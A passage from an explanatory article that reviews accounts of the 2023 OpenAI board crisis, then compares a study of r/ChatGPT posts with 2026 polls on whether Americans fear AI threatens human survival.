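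Because the board had explained so little, many people guessed it had acted out of fear of the technology. News reports that week described a letter in which OpenAI researchers had supposedly warned the directors about a powerful discovery called Q*. Other reporters' sources denied the board had received it. Shear said the board had not removed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety.

Later evidence points mainly to a loss of trust. The law firm WilmerHale investigated for OpenAI and concluded in March 2024 that the relationship between Altman and the board had broken down. It found that concerns about product safety, the pace of development and the company's finances were not the cause, and that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. In a podcast interview that May, Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted against him, said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's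 release from Twitter, that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures. In testimony made public in 2025, Sutskever said he had written the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying.

At least in Toner's account, safety was part of the dispute, because directors can't check whether a company is being careful if they can't trust what its chief executive tells them. Altman and Sutskever had both signed the extinction statement six months earlier, so the dispute wasn't simply between people who feared AI and people who didn't.

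No published account of r/Futurology's threads about the crisis has come to light.

### Later studies and polls

For *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), Dai, Garcia and colleagues analysed 137,154 posts on r/ChatGPT from December 2022 to November 2025. They used one program to find recurring themes and a language model to label the posts containing each one. They report that scenarios of social collapse or existential threat appeared in 1.9% of posts in January 2023 and 1.3% in April 2025. The overall downward trend was small and did not remain statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of themes tested.

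The share of posts predicting AI's future development fell much more clearly, from 5.6% to 1.7%. Dai and colleagues think users came to see ChatGPT as an ordinary product and lost interest in speculating about it. This seems likely for r/ChatGPT, where most people come to talk about using the product, but it may not apply to r/Futurology, which exists for speculation about the future.

Concern about survival looks far more common in polls. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (Our World in Data, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, November 2026). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, October 2026) found that 64% of US adults thought AI was developing too fast, while only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Many people were already concerned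 in 2023. *Measuring the Machine* cites a survey of 2,407 paid online respondents in the United States in which 59% expressed support, but the paper groups the pause letter and the extinction statement together, so it is unclear which one they supported.

The 73% is a share of people and the 1.3% is a share of posts, so the gap between them doesn't mean that Reddit users were unusually calm. Pollsters asked everyone in their sample, including people who had never thought about the question, and "somewhat concerned" is an easy answer to give. A forum user has to think of the subject unprompted and consider it worth writing about, so someone who is quite worried about extinction may still post only about ChatGPT outages.

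Pollsters also try to make their samples resemble the whole adult population, whereas forum users choose to take part. Polls are therefore much better for estimating how many people hold a view. But a respondent who thinks AI is developing too fast might be worried about work, war or schoolchildren's essays, and a poll with fixed answers won't show which unless it includes a question about reasons. Forum comments often give reasons, and the replies show other users' objections.
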